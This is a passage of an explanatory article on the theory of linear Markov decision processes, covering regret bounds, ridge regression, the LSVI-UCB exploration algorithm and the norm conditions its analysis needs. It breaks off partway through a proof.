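# Linear Markov decision processes, and how far their guarantees extend to neural networks through the neural tangent kernel

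## What is the learning problem, and why does it need structure?

A linear Markov decision process, or linear MDP, is a model of sequential decision making in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. It is used in the theory of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by trial and error. In a linear MDP, an agent can provably learn to act well after a number of trials that depends on the number of features, not on the number of situations it might meet. Researchers have extended the argument behind this guarantee to kernel methods and, through the neural tangent kernel, to very wide neural networks. Most practical reinforcement learning uses neural networks, so it matters how much of the guarantee still holds for them.

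### Episodes, values and regret

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a random next state, whose probabilities depend only on s and a. In the episodic version, the process restarts after each episode of H steps. At step h, the reward rₕ(s,a) lies between 0 and 1, and the environment draws the next state from a distribution Pₕ(·|s,a). The agent does not initially know these distributions, which may differ from step to step. Over K episodes, it takes T = KH steps.

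A policy π is a rule that names an action for every state at every step. Its value function Vₕ^π(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end for an agent that stands in s and follows π. The action-value function, or Q-function, Qₕ^π(s,a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a and follows π afterwards. Both lie between 0 and H. They satisfy the Bellman equation, by which the value of acting now is the reward now plus the expected value of wherever one lands:

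Qₕ^π(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + E[Vₕ₊₁^π(s′)]

The best attainable Q-function, Q⋆, obeys a version of this with a maximum inside:

Qₕ⋆(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + E[max over a′ of Qₕ₊₁⋆(s′,a′)]

The value after the last step is zero. The operation on the right is the Bellman backup. It turns any function for step h+1 into a function for step h, so someone who knew the probabilities could compute Q⋆ by starting at the last step and applying the backup H times. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the best final action gives a reward of 0.9 in state x and 0.5 in state y. A first action that gives no reward and leads to x or y with equal chance has value 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.7. A first action that gives a reward of 0.3 and always leads to y is better, with value 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state is called the greedy policy. The greedy policy for Q⋆ is optimal, so a learner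 only needs to estimate Q⋆ well.

The usual yardstick for such a learner is regret. If it follows policy πₖ in episode k, starting from state s₁ᵏ, then

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V₁⋆(s₁ᵏ) − V₁^(πₖ)(s₁ᵏ)]

which is the total reward lost over K episodes compared with always following the best policy. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, contrast this with classical statistics, which scores an estimate by its risk and charges nothing for what the statistician gave up while collecting the data. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to K. Regret of order √K means that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

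A regret bound also limits how many episodes it takes to find a policy within ε of the best, provided every episode begins in the same state. If we run K episodes and pick one of the K policies at random, its expected shortfall is exactly Regret(K)/K, and by Markov's inequality its actual shortfall is at most three times that with probability at least 2/3. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) and *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) both convert their bounds this way. With S states, A actions and regret of order √(H²SAT), the expected shortfall is of order √(H³SA/K), which drops below ε once K reaches the order of H³SA/ε². Converting in the other direction gives a weaker regret bound. A learner that spends about 1/ε² steps finding an ε-optimal policy and then sticks to it gets regret of order T^(2/3) rather than √T, which is one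 reason theorists aim for regret bounds directly.

### The price of a table

The regret in that example, √(H²SAT), is the benchmark for tabular learning, in which the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state-action pair. Some algorithms reach it up to logarithmic factors. Jamieson's University of Washington lecture *Linear Function Approximation* gives the rate for one of them as H^(3/2)√(SAK), which is the same quantity written in terms of episodes K instead of steps T.

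No algorithm can do better across all environments of a given size. Jin and colleagues (2018) state the lower bound, and *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves it in full using a family of environments designed to be hard. The agent begins in a waiting room and chooses when to leave. It then moves down a tree to one of many leaves, where it takes one more action and enters either a good state or a bad state for the rest of the episode. The bad state gives no reward. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only from a fixed step onwards, late enough that the agent loses no reward by staying in the waiting room. Every action at a leaf leads to the two states with equal probability, except that one action, at one leaf and one step, slightly raises the probability of the good state. There are on the order of HSA combinations of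 action, leaf and step to try.

The special combination raises the probability of reaching the good state by ε/H. The good state gives reward for on the order of H steps, so a policy that misses the combination loses about ε. Detecting a bias of ε/H in a coin takes about H²/ε² tosses. Doing this for all HSA combinations takes about H³SA/ε² episodes, which agrees with the count derived from the regret bound. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the moment of leaving no longer matters and the requirement falls by a factor of H, but it is still proportional to SA.

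This is infeasible for a board game like Go. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, computed the exact number of legal positions on a standard board, which is about 2.08 × 10^170. With that number as S, the theorem of Domingues and colleagues, constants included, implies that a learner needs more than 10^170 episodes to find a policy that comes within a twenty-fourth of the maximum possible reward. A machine playing a billion games a second for a billion years would play only about 3 × 10^25.

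The theorem concerns the worst environment with that many states, and Go, whose rules are fixed and known, is far from the worst. But the number does rule out any method whose guarantee depends only on S and A. To learn in a large state space, a learner must be able to assume that experience in one state gives information about others.

### Features and ridge regression

Function approximation builds in that assumption by replacing the table with a family of functions that has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. The simplest family uses a feature map φ, which describes each state-action pair by d numbers, and consists of all functions of the form φ(s,a)ᵀw, where w is a vector of d weights. Jamieson lists polynomials, Fourier features and the output of a neural network with fixed weights as possible choices for φ. A table is the special case in which every state-action pair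 has its own coordinate, so d = SA and each weight is one cell of the table.

Fitting the weights is a regression problem, and the basic tool is ridge regression. Given feature vectors φ₁, …, φₙ and observed numbers y₁, …, yₙ, it picks the w that minimizes

Σᵢ (yᵢ − φᵢᵀw)² + λ‖w‖²

where the small penalty λ keeps the problem well behaved when data are scarce. The solution is

ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢyᵢ, with Λ = Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI

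The matrix Λ is a running record of which directions in feature space the data have covered. Suppose the observations really are linear, yᵢ = φᵢᵀw⋆ plus independent noise of size σ. Then with high probability the prediction error at any feature vector φ is at most of order

σ√d · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

plus a small term from the penalty. Jamieson gives a short proof for the case without a penalty. Rescale the error ŵ − w⋆ by Λ^(1/2). In any one direction the rescaled error is a weighted sum of the noise terms, with spread no larger than σ. To control all directions together, lay a grid of at most 6^d directions over the sphere and add up the failure probabilities. The price of so many simultaneous guarantees is the logarithm of 6^d under a square root, which is where √d comes from. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then turns the bound on the weights into a bound on predictions.

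The results that follow depend mainly on the factor √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). In the tabular case, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is 1/(n+λ), where n is the number of visits to the state-action pair, so the error shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate. In general, 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) acts as an effective number of samples in the direction φ. This number can be high even for a state the agent has never seen, if the agent has seen many states with similar features.

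### Why exploration is harder than regression

Reinforcement learning is harder than regression partly because the learner's own choices determine its data. A regression bound is weak in any direction the data have not covered, and an agent that acts greedily on poor early estimates may never collect data there.

Jin and colleagues (2018) illustrate the danger with an old example, the combination lock. In each of the first H/2 steps, one action keeps the agent in a special state and every other action throws it out for the rest of the episode. Only an agent still in the special state after those steps collects any reward. Q-learning is a standard method that adjusts its Q-estimates after every step. If the estimates start at zero and the agent explores only through occasional random actions, it sees no reward and every estimate stays at zero until it happens on the whole correct sequence.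 The chance of success in one episode is at most A^(−H/2). With four actions and forty steps, that means about 10^12 episodes, for a problem that needs no more than two states. The count H³SA/ε² for this problem, with ε = 1 and constants and logarithms left out, is about half a million. The difference comes from exploring deliberately. The usual way to do this is optimism, which means acting on an upper estimate of each action's value so that poorly explored options get tried.

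The other obstacle lies in the numbers the learner regresses on. In ordinary regression yᵢ is a measurement. To estimate Qₕ⋆, the learner would like to regress on the reward plus the true best value of the next state, but it does not know that value, so it uses

yᵢ = rᵢ + max over a′ of Q̂ₕ₊₁(sᵢ′,a′)

where Q̂ₕ₊₁ is its own estimate for the following step. Starting from the last step and running ridge regression backwards on such targets is called least-squares value iteration. Errors now travel. Jamieson shows that the final policy can fall short by up to twice the sum, over all H steps, of the largest error in each approximate backup. If the backup of an estimated function is not itself linear in the features, part of that error never goes away, however much data arrives. There is a subtler statistical problem too. The learner has computed Q̂ₕ₊₁ from the same episodes that it now uses to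 fit Q̂ₕ, so the noise in the targets is no longer independent of the function that defines them, and the simple proof above does not apply.

When H = 1, there is no next state and so there are no estimated targets. The problem reduces to the linear bandit, a well-understood problem in which the learner repeatedly picks an action and observes a noisy linear reward. According to *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2019), naively adapting bandit algorithms by treating an MDP as H bandits in a row gives regret exponential in H.

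How serious these obstacles are depends on where the data come from. The easiest case is access to a simulator, also called a generative model, which returns a reward and a next state for any state-action pair the learner queries. Go is an example, since a program can set up any position. The learner then doesn't need to explore. In the tabular case, querying every pair equally often is enough for the best known sample counts. With linear features, Jamieson describes how to choose at most d(d+1)/2 pairs in advance so that n queries per step, plus a small rounding overhead, push φᵀΛ⁻¹φ below d/n for every pair in the environment, including those never queried. Fresh queries at each step also remove the dependence between targets and data. The total is about d²H⁵/ε² queries, independent of S and A, provided that the backup of every linear function is again linear in the features, a condition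 called Bellman completeness.

At the other extreme, the learner receives a fixed dataset that someone else collected and cannot add to it. How well it can learn then depends on the dataset's coverage. In Jamieson's version of the guarantee, the error is of order √(dH⁴C/n), where n is the number of recorded episodes and C measures how badly the dataset covers the directions that some policy could visit. If the data miss one reachable direction entirely, C is infinite and the guarantee puts no limit on the error.

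Online exploration, the setting for most of the theory of linear MDPs, has no such dataset and no simulator. The learner gathers its own data, but only by acting from the start of each episode. For example, a robot has to climb a staircase to learn what happens at the top. Regret is the natural measure of performance in this setting, and the difficulty illustrated by the combination lock arises here.

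### Where the linear model comes from

Jin and colleagues (2019) trace the linear MDP assumption to Bradtke and Barto's 1996 work on least-squares methods for temporal-difference learning (learning values by moving each estimate towards the reward plus the current estimate at the next state) and to Melo and Ribeiro's 2007 work on Q-learning with linear function approximation. This earlier work produced algorithms, but no proof that they needed only polynomially many samples.

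Yang and Wang (2019), in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*, studied a learner with a simulator in the discounted setting. This setting has no final step, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, so 1/(1−γ) roughly corresponds to H. Under an extra condition on the features, their algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy from about d/(ε²(1−γ)³) sampled transitions, regardless of the number of states, and they prove a matching lower bound.

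Jin and colleagues (2019) then removed the need for a simulator. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, adds an optimistic bonus to least-squares value iteration. Its regret is of order √(d³H³T) up to logarithms, with no dependence on S or A. This is an improvement only when d is small. In the tabular case, where d = SA, the bound is worse than the tabular benchmark by a factor of SA√H. Yang and Wang independently obtained an exploration result around the same time, but for transitions that are fully described by a fairly small matrix of unknown numbers. Jin and colleagues allow the unknown part of the transitions to have infinitely many degrees of freedom, so no finite amount of data could determine it. Their algorithm still works because it only uses the expected values of a limited class of functions under those transitions.

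## What does the linear MDP assumption say, and what follows from it?

Jin and colleagues define a linear MDP as follows. The learner knows a feature map φ with d features. For every step h there exist a vector θₕ of d numbers and a list μₕ of d signed measures over the states, such that for every state, action and next state

Pₕ(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μₕ(s′) and rₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θₕ

The learner knows neither μₕ nor θₕ. A signed measure is like a probability distribution, except that it can assign negative amounts to some states and its total need not be 1. Only the combination φ(s,a)·μₕ has to be a probability distribution. The definition also requires that every feature vector has length at most 1, and that θₕ and μₕ(S), the vector of the d measures' totals, each have length at most √d.

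In a linear MDP, probabilities and rewards are linear in φ, but φ itself can be arbitrarily complicated. *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) notes that deep networks can represent both φ and μ. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2023) notes that an MDP that is linear in some features is also linear in any larger set that contains them, though the added features increase d in every guarantee.

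*Linear MDPs*, course slides by Brantley and Kakade, presents the transition probabilities of one step as a table with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state. In a linear MDP this table is the product of two smaller ones, the features φ (SA rows, d columns) and the measures (d rows, S columns), so its rank is at most d. The learner knows φ. If it had to learn φ as well, the problem would be a low-rank MDP, which is harder.

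### Two special cases and an example

Any finite MDP is linear in the tabular features, which give each state-action pair its own coordinate, so d = SA. For the pair (s,a), the corresponding entry of μₕ is the distribution Pₕ(·|s,a), and the entry of θₕ is the reward. Each of the SA measures has total mass 1, so μₕ(S) is a vector of ones with Euclidean norm exactly √d, which explains why the bound on this norm is √d.

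In the other standard case, the features are nonnegative and sum to 1, and each μₕ⁽ⁱ⁾ is a probability distribution. A transition then amounts to picking one of d hidden types, type i with probability φᵢ(s,a), and drawing the next state from that type's distribution. Brantley and Kakade compare this to a topic model, in which a document mixes a few topics. Many papers consider only this case, including *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025).

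Suppose there are two possible next states, A and B, and the features are (p, 1−p), where p depends on the current state and action. The first measure assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, and the second assigns 0.2 to A and 0.8 to B. With θ = (1, 0), the reward is p. An action with p = 1 has reward 1 and usually leads to A, while an action with p = 0 has reward 0 and usually leads to B. For any other action, the reward and next-state probabilities are weighted averages of those two cases, with weights p and 1−p.

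The features in this example always sum to 1, and a similar constraint holds in general. The probabilities of all next states must add up to 1, so φ(s,a)·μₕ(S) = 1 for every state-action pair. All feature vectors therefore lie on a single hyperplane, as Jin and colleagues observe. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022) notes that no feature vector can be shorter than 1/√d, because μₕ(S) has length at most √d. The example reaches this limit at p = 0.5, where its feature vector (0.5, 0.5) has length 1/√2.

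### Why every backup is linear

Take any function V of the next state with values between 0 and H. It does not have to be linear or smooth, or to be the value of any policy. Its expected value after action a in state s is

E[V(s′)] = ∫ V(s′) φ(s,a)·dμₕ(s′) = φ(s,a)·∫ V dμₕ

The feature vector does not depend on the next state, so it comes out of the integral. What remains, ∫V dμₕ, is a vector of d numbers, one average of V for each measure. With finitely many states it is the sum of V(s′)μₕ(s′) over s′. Adding the reward gives the whole Bellman backup:

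rₕ(s,a) + E[V(s′)] = φ(s,a)·w, where w = θₕ + ∫ V dμₕ

The vector θₕ has length at most √d. If ∫V dμₕ has length at most H√d, then w has length at most (H+1)√d, which Jin and colleagues round up to 2H√d. The condition on ∫V dμₕ needs some care, as explained below.

In the example, let V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 0. The two averages are 0.9 and 0.2, so w = (1 + 0.9, 0 + 0.2) = (1.9, 0.2). At p = 0.5 the formula gives 0.95 + 0.10 = 1.05. A direct calculation also gives 1.05, because the reward is 0.5 and the expected next value is the chance of reaching A, which is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The same w works for every p, and so for every state-action pair, however many there are.

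Let V be the value function of some policy π from step h+1 onwards. The backup of V is Qₕ^π, so the Q-function of every policy is linear in φ. A policy that picks its actions by an arbitrary rule can have a value function that varies erratically from state to state, but its Q-function is still φ(s,a)·w for some w. The optimal Q-function is linear for the same reason. The policies and value functions do not have to be linear. For example, the optimal value of a state is a maximum over actions, and a maximum of linear functions is usually not linear.

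The linear functions therefore satisfy Bellman completeness, meaning that the backup of any linear function is linear. Brantley and Kakade emphasize that a linear MDP satisfies the stronger property that the backup of any bounded function is linear. Optimistic algorithms need this stronger property because they add an exploration bonus to their estimates and cap the result at H, so the function they back up is no longer linear. Each step of least-squares value iteration in a linear MDP is thus an ordinary regression problem with a correct model, and no error would remain with unlimited data.

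The argument relies much more on the linear transitions than on the linear rewards. If the reward is known, it can be any function, because the learner only has to estimate φ(s,a)·∫V dμₕ and add the reward to it. Wang, Yan and Fan drop the linear-reward condition for this reason in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model*.

### What the norm bounds are for

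The environment depends on φ, μ and θ only through the products φ·μ and φ·θ, so halving every feature and doubling both μ and θ leaves it unchanged. The bounds fix the scale, and the analysis of LSVI-UCB uses them in three places.

The bound on the features limits the total exploration bonus. The bonus at a feature vector φ is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the factor from the ridge regression bound. If features have length at most 1 and the ridge penalty λ is 1, the squares of this factor sum to at most 2d·log(1+K) over K episodes. Without a bound on feature length, a single long enough vector could make this sum arbitrarily large.

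The same bound helps keep the class of value functions the algorithm can produce small. A weight vector and a d × d matrix describe each function, and because both are bounded, a finite grid can approximate the whole class. The covering argument relies on this approximation to handle the dependence between targets and data.

The bounds on θₕ and μₕ limit the norm of the true weights w. This limits the error that ridge regression introduces by shrinking its estimates towards zero, which is at most √λ‖w‖·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). If ‖w‖ is at most 2H√d, this error is smaller than the error from noise, which is of order dH·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), and the bonus covers both.

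The original definition is too weak for this last use. A bound on μₕ(S) limits only the total of each measure. If a measure is signed, large positive and negative amounts can cancel in that total but not in ∫V dμₕ. Golowich and colleagues point out that Jin and colleagues' proof needs a stronger condition than their definition states.

The total μ(S) can be within its limit while ∫V dμ is far too large. Let the features be (0.8, 0.001x), where x lies between −1 and 1 and depends on the action. Let the first measure give 0.625 to each of the states A and B, and let the second give 500 to A and −500 to B. The probability of A is then 0.5 + 0.5x, which is a valid transition rule, and μ(S) = (1.25, 0) is within the limit of √2. But for V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 0, the vector ∫V dμ is (0.625, 500), when its length should be at most √2. Ridge regression with λ = 1 would make little use of the second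 feature until the number of episodes approached a million, even though the transition probabilities vary only through that feature.

Later work states the condition directly. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) requires ∫f dμₕ to have length at most √d for every function f with values between −1 and 1, and Brantley and Kakade use the same condition. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) replaces negative amounts with their absolute values before summing, and requires the resulting vector to have length at most D√d. The constant D also appears in its bound on the weights. If the measures are probability distributions, there are no negative amounts to cancel positive ones, so the bound on μₕ(S) is enough.

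None of this excludes any environments, because one can always choose coordinates in which the bounds hold. In the example above, the features ((1+x)/2, (1−x)/2) are a linear transformation of the old ones and describe the same environment, with one measure putting all its weight on A and the other on B. Jin and colleagues say that their bounds hold "without loss of generality" but do not prove it. *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, 2020) gives a proof.

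The stronger condition can also be met this way. If the features span all d dimensions (redundant dimensions can be dropped if they don't), a theorem of Fritz John about convex bodies gives a linear change of coordinates after which no feature vector is longer than 1, while the convex hull of the feature vectors and their negatives contains a ball of radius 1/√d. For any f between −1 and 1, let v = ∫f dμₕ. For each feature vector, φ·v is the expected value of f, so it lies between −1 and 1. The inner product with v therefore lies between −1 and 1 for every point of the hull, including the point at distance 1/√d from the origin in the direction of v. The inner product at that point is ‖v‖/√d, so ‖v‖ is at most √d. The same argument applied to the rewards gives the bound on θₕ.

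### A transition model that nobody can learn in full

With a finite number S of states, the unknown measures contain S·d numbers per step. Wang and colleagues note that this count is enormous when S is enormous, despite the linear structure. If the states form a continuum, the count is infinite even when d = 2, so Golowich and colleagues call linear MDPs non-parametric.

For any one function V, the learner needs only the d-dimensional vector ∫V dμₕ. Jin and colleagues show that least-squares value iteration implicitly uses an estimated transition distribution, which puts weight φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(sᵢ,aᵢ) on the state that followed the i-th recorded state-action pair. This can be a very poor estimate of the true distribution. If the true distribution is continuous, it gives probability zero to the finitely many recorded states on which the estimate puts all its weight. But the estimate still gives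 accurate averages of the value functions that the algorithm uses.

Suppose that in the two-feature example the next state is a number between 0 and 1 instead of A or B, and each of the two measures is an unknown density. The backup of V(s′) = s′ depends only on the means of the two densities, so we can learn it without learning the full curves. An average over n draws estimates each mean to within about 1/√n, whatever the shape of the curves.

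Wang and colleagues show that a learner can find a good policy from an explicit model even when that model is crude. They assume a simulator and a set of d "anchor" state-action pairs such that every feature vector is a weighted average of the anchors' feature vectors. The learner draws N next states from each anchor, averages the observed frequencies with the same weights to estimate the transition table, and then computes a good policy as if the estimate were exact. In the discounted setting, the number of samples needed roughly matches Yang and Wang's optimal rate. That rate does not depend on the number of states S, so most entries of a large table are never estimated accurately.

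Golowich and colleagues do not need a simulator. They prove that every linear MDP of the kind they study has what they call an emulator, a small set of estimated transitions accurate enough to compute the backups needed for exploration, and they find one by convex optimization.

### Linear mixtures and the linear quadratic regulator

Several other models of decision making carry the word "linear", and they make different things known. The closest is the linear mixture MDP, in which

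Pₕ(s′|s,a) = θₕ·ψ(s,a,s′)

Here ψ is a known function of the state, the action and the next state, and θₕ is an unknown vector of d numbers. In the simplest version, described in *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling* (2022), the learner has d complete models of the environment, and the true environment is a weighted average of them with unknown weights. In a linear MDP, by contrast, the mixing weights φ(s,a) are known and depend on the state-action pair, while the distributions they mix are unknown.

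When predicting V(s′) by regression, the learner in a linear mixture can use the sum of ψ(s,a,s′)V(s′) over all next states as the feature vector. The unknown weight vector is then θₕ for every V, so all the data help to estimate the same d numbers. In a linear MDP, the feature vector stays fixed and the weight vector to be estimated, w = θₕ + ∫V dμₕ, changes with V. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* gives this as the reason that linear MDPs are statistically harder to analyse, since V itself depends on the data. However, the learner in a linear MDP never has to sum over next states, which can take too much computation when there are many.

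For a given d, neither the linear MDP model nor the linear mixture model contains the other. If an environment's transition table has full rank and the learner already knows it, the environment is a linear mixture with d = 1, but as a linear MDP it needs as many features as the rank of the table. If the table is unknown, the linear MDP needs fewer features. It needs d = SA, while the linear mixture needs d = S²A, one coordinate for every triple of state, action and next state, as *Learning Stochastic Shortest Path with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) sets out.

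Linear MDPs and linear mixtures overlap when the unknown measures are linear in known features of the next state. Suppose that P(s′|s,a) = χ(s′)ᵀMφ(s,a), where χ is a known list of d₁ features of the next state, φ has d₂ entries and M is an unknown d₁ × d₂ matrix. This is a linear MDP with μ(s′) = Mᵀχ(s′), and also a linear mixture whose d₁d₂ unknown parameters are the entries of M. Yang and Wang obtained their exploration result for this case. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) calls such environments parametric linear MDPs.

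In the linear quadratic regulator, a model from control theory, the state is a vector, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and costs are quadratic. Two unknown matrices describe the dynamics completely, so, as Jin and colleagues note, the model has finitely many degrees of freedom. It is not a linear MDP in the obvious features, which are the products of pairs of coordinates of the state and action. The expected value of a quadratic function of the next state is quadratic in the current state and action, so those features work for quadratic V, but not for every V. For example, if V is 1 when one coordinate of the next state exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the noise is Gaussian, the expected value of V is an S-shaped function of the current state and action, which is not quadratic.

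### Why the transitions have to be linear

The regulator suggests that one could ask for less than a linear MDP, for instance only that the backup of every linear Q-function is linear. Proposition 5.1 of Jin and colleagues shows that one version of this weaker request is not weaker at all. Assume that there are finitely many states and that in every state at least two actions have different feature vectors. Suppose that for every linear function Q and every policy π, the backup

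r(s,a) + E[Q(s′, π(s′))]

is linear in φ. Then the transition probabilities must be linear in φ.

The proof isolates the probability of moving to a single state by subtracting one backup from another. Let x be a state with two actions, a₀ and a₁, that have different features, and let w₀ be a weight vector for which the linear function Q₀ = φ·w₀ is exactly 1 higher at (x, a₀) than at (x, a₁). Let one policy take a₀ in x and another take a₁, and let them agree in every other state. Subtracting the backup of Q₀ under the second policy from the backup under the first cancels the rewards and the contributions of every next state other than x, which leaves P(x|s,a) times 1. Both backups are linear in φ by assumption, so P(x|s,a) is too. Repeating this for each state gives the full set of measures.

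In the two-state example, suppose state A has one action with features (1, 0) and another with features (0, 1), and let w₀ = (1, 0). At a state-action pair with features (p, 1−p), the two backups differ by the probability of reaching A, which is 0.9p + 0.2(1−p). The weights 0.9 and 0.2 are the values the two measures assign to A. The rewards must also be linear, because the backup of the zero function is r.

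So under these mild conditions, an environment is linear, apart from the norm bounds, exactly when the backups of linear functions stay linear for all policies. The requirement that this hold for all policies is the result's weak point. The two policies in the proof can both be bad, and a learner that always acts greedily on its own estimates never needs to back up a function under either of them. Jin and colleagues note that their proof uses linear backups only for the value functions that LSVI-UCB can produce. That is a smaller class, and the proposition leaves open whether efficient learning is possible when only some backups are linear.

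## How does an algorithm use the assumption to explore efficiently?

LSVI-UCB, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, mainly changes least-squares value iteration by adding a bonus to the estimated value of each action. The bonus is large when the learner has little data on actions with similar features. The learner picks the action with the highest estimate, bonus included, so it goes either where it expects high rewards or where it knows little.

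### One episode of LSVI-UCB

Before episode k, the learner has k−1 recorded episodes. It works backwards from the last step, starting from an estimate of zero for everything after the end. At each step h it computes

Λₕ = Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI

wₕ = Λₕ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢ [rᵢ + max over a of Qₕ₊₁(sᵢ′,a)]

Qₕ(s,a) = min{ φ(s,a)·wₕ + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s,a)), H }

The sums run over the recorded episodes. For episode i, φᵢ is the feature vector of the state-action pair the agent visited at step h, rᵢ is the reward it received and sᵢ′ is the next state. The first line builds the Gram matrix, which measures how well the data cover each direction in feature space. The second line is ridge regression, with the reward plus the estimated value of the next state as the target. The third line adds the bonus, scaled by β, and caps the result at H because no policy can collect more reward than that.

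After this backward pass, the agent makes a forward pass, in which it plays one episode and takes the action with the highest Qₕ in each state it reaches. It then adds the new transitions to its records and repeats both passes.

For each Qₕ, the learner stores a vector of d weights and a d × d matrix instead of a value for every state, and it evaluates the formula only at states the agent has reached. This takes memory of order d²H + dAT, mostly for the feature vectors of all A actions at every visited state. The slowest part is computing the maximum in the second line. The estimates change after every episode, so the learner must re-evaluate Qₕ₊₁ for each action at up to K recorded states, and each evaluation takes about d² operations. Over T steps the runtime is of order d²AKT.

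Neither requirement depends on the number of states, but the runtime grows with the square of the number of episodes, K. With d = H = A = 10 and K = 100,000, the algorithm needs about 10^14 operations. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a variant that recalculates its estimates only when the determinant of a Gram matrix has doubled. This happens at most about dH times, up to logarithmic factors, so the runtime grows linearly with K.

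### The bonus as uncertainty in one direction

The quantity m = 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is the effective number of samples in the direction φ. The bonus is β/√m, the usual form of a statistical error after m observations.

Take the two-feature example, in which an action has features (p, 1−p), and let λ = 1. Suppose the agent has taken the action with p = 1 ninety-nine times and no other action. The Gram matrix is then diagonal, with entries 100 and 1. The action with p = 1 has an effective sample count of 100 and a bonus of 0.1β. The action with p = 0 has an effective count of 1, which comes entirely from the ridge penalty, and a bonus of β. The action with p = 0.5 has an effective count of about 4 and a bonus of about 0.5β. The agent has never tried this action either, but it already has data on one of the two distributions that the action mixes.

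With tabular features, the bonus is β/√(n+λ) after n visits to a state-action pair. Jamieson's *Linear MDPs and Online RL* presents LSVI-UCB as the tabular algorithm UCB-VI with the visit counts replaced by √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

A bonus at a late step also raises the estimated value of earlier actions that lead there, because the regression targets at step h include the maximum of Qₕ₊₁, which contains the bonus. In the combination lock, suppose the agent has found the first five correct actions but has rarely got further. It has little data on the sixth step, so the estimates there are high, and the backward pass carries them to the first five steps. The agent therefore repeats the five correct actions to try something new at the sixth. The estimated values of wrong actions fall over time, because the agent has often seen what follows them and the bonuses there have shrunk.

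### What the guarantee says

Jin and colleagues prove that there is a constant c with the following property. Set λ = 1 and β = c·dH√ι, where ι = log(2dT/p) and p is the failure probability one is willing to accept. Then, with probability at least 1−p, the regret of LSVI-UCB in any linear MDP is at most of order

√(d³H³T) · ι

*Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) uses the form √(d³H⁴K), which is the same as this bound up to logarithms because T = KH. For the combination lock with four actions and forty steps, tabular features give d = 8. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average loss then falls to 1 after about 1.3 billion episodes. Random exploration needs about 4^20, or 10^12, episodes because the agent must choose the correct action in each of the first twenty steps.

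### Why H linear bandits in a row do not work

A simpler idea is to run a separate linear bandit algorithm for each step, counting the estimated value of the next state as part of the reward. This leads to regret exponential in H because of how errors in the targets pass through the regression.

Suppose the data of a linear bandit lie along the d coordinate axes and every target is too high by ε. The regression then overestimates each of the d weights by about ε, so its prediction for the feature vector (1,…,1)/√d, which has length 1, is too high by about √d·ε. If the estimates at each step supply the targets for the step before, the error can grow by a factor of √d at every step. With d = 10 and a horizon of 10 steps, it can grow by a factor of 100,000.

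In a linear MDP, the vectors along the axes and (1,…,1)/√d cannot all be feature vectors, because φ·μₕ(S) = 1 for every feature vector φ. The vectors along the axes force every entry of μₕ(S) to be 1, which would give (1,…,1)/√d a total probability of √d. More generally, suppose that the estimated value of each next state s′ is wrong by e(s′). The true backup then changes by the expected value of e(s′), which is linear in the features, so the regression reproduces this change, apart from a small effect of the ridge penalty. An average of errors is never larger than the largest error, so errors from different steps add up but do not multiply. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a textbook that also covers LSVI-UCB, notes that the new error from each regression is itself linear in φ, so it is confined to the directions that the data have not yet covered.

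### The regression has the right target

The proof begins with one regression, at one step of one episode. Let V be the learner's value estimate for the following step, so V(s′) is the maximum of Qₕ₊₁(s′,a) over actions. Because the transitions are linear, the backup of V is φ·w with w = θₕ + ∫V dμₕ. Each regression target therefore equals φᵢ·w + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is the difference between V(sᵢ′) and its expected value. Substituting this into the formula for the estimated weights ŵ gives

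ŵ − w = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢηᵢ − λΛ⁻¹w

The first term comes from noise and the second from the ridge penalty. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the prediction error at any feature vector φ is at most

√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) · (Z + √λ‖w‖)

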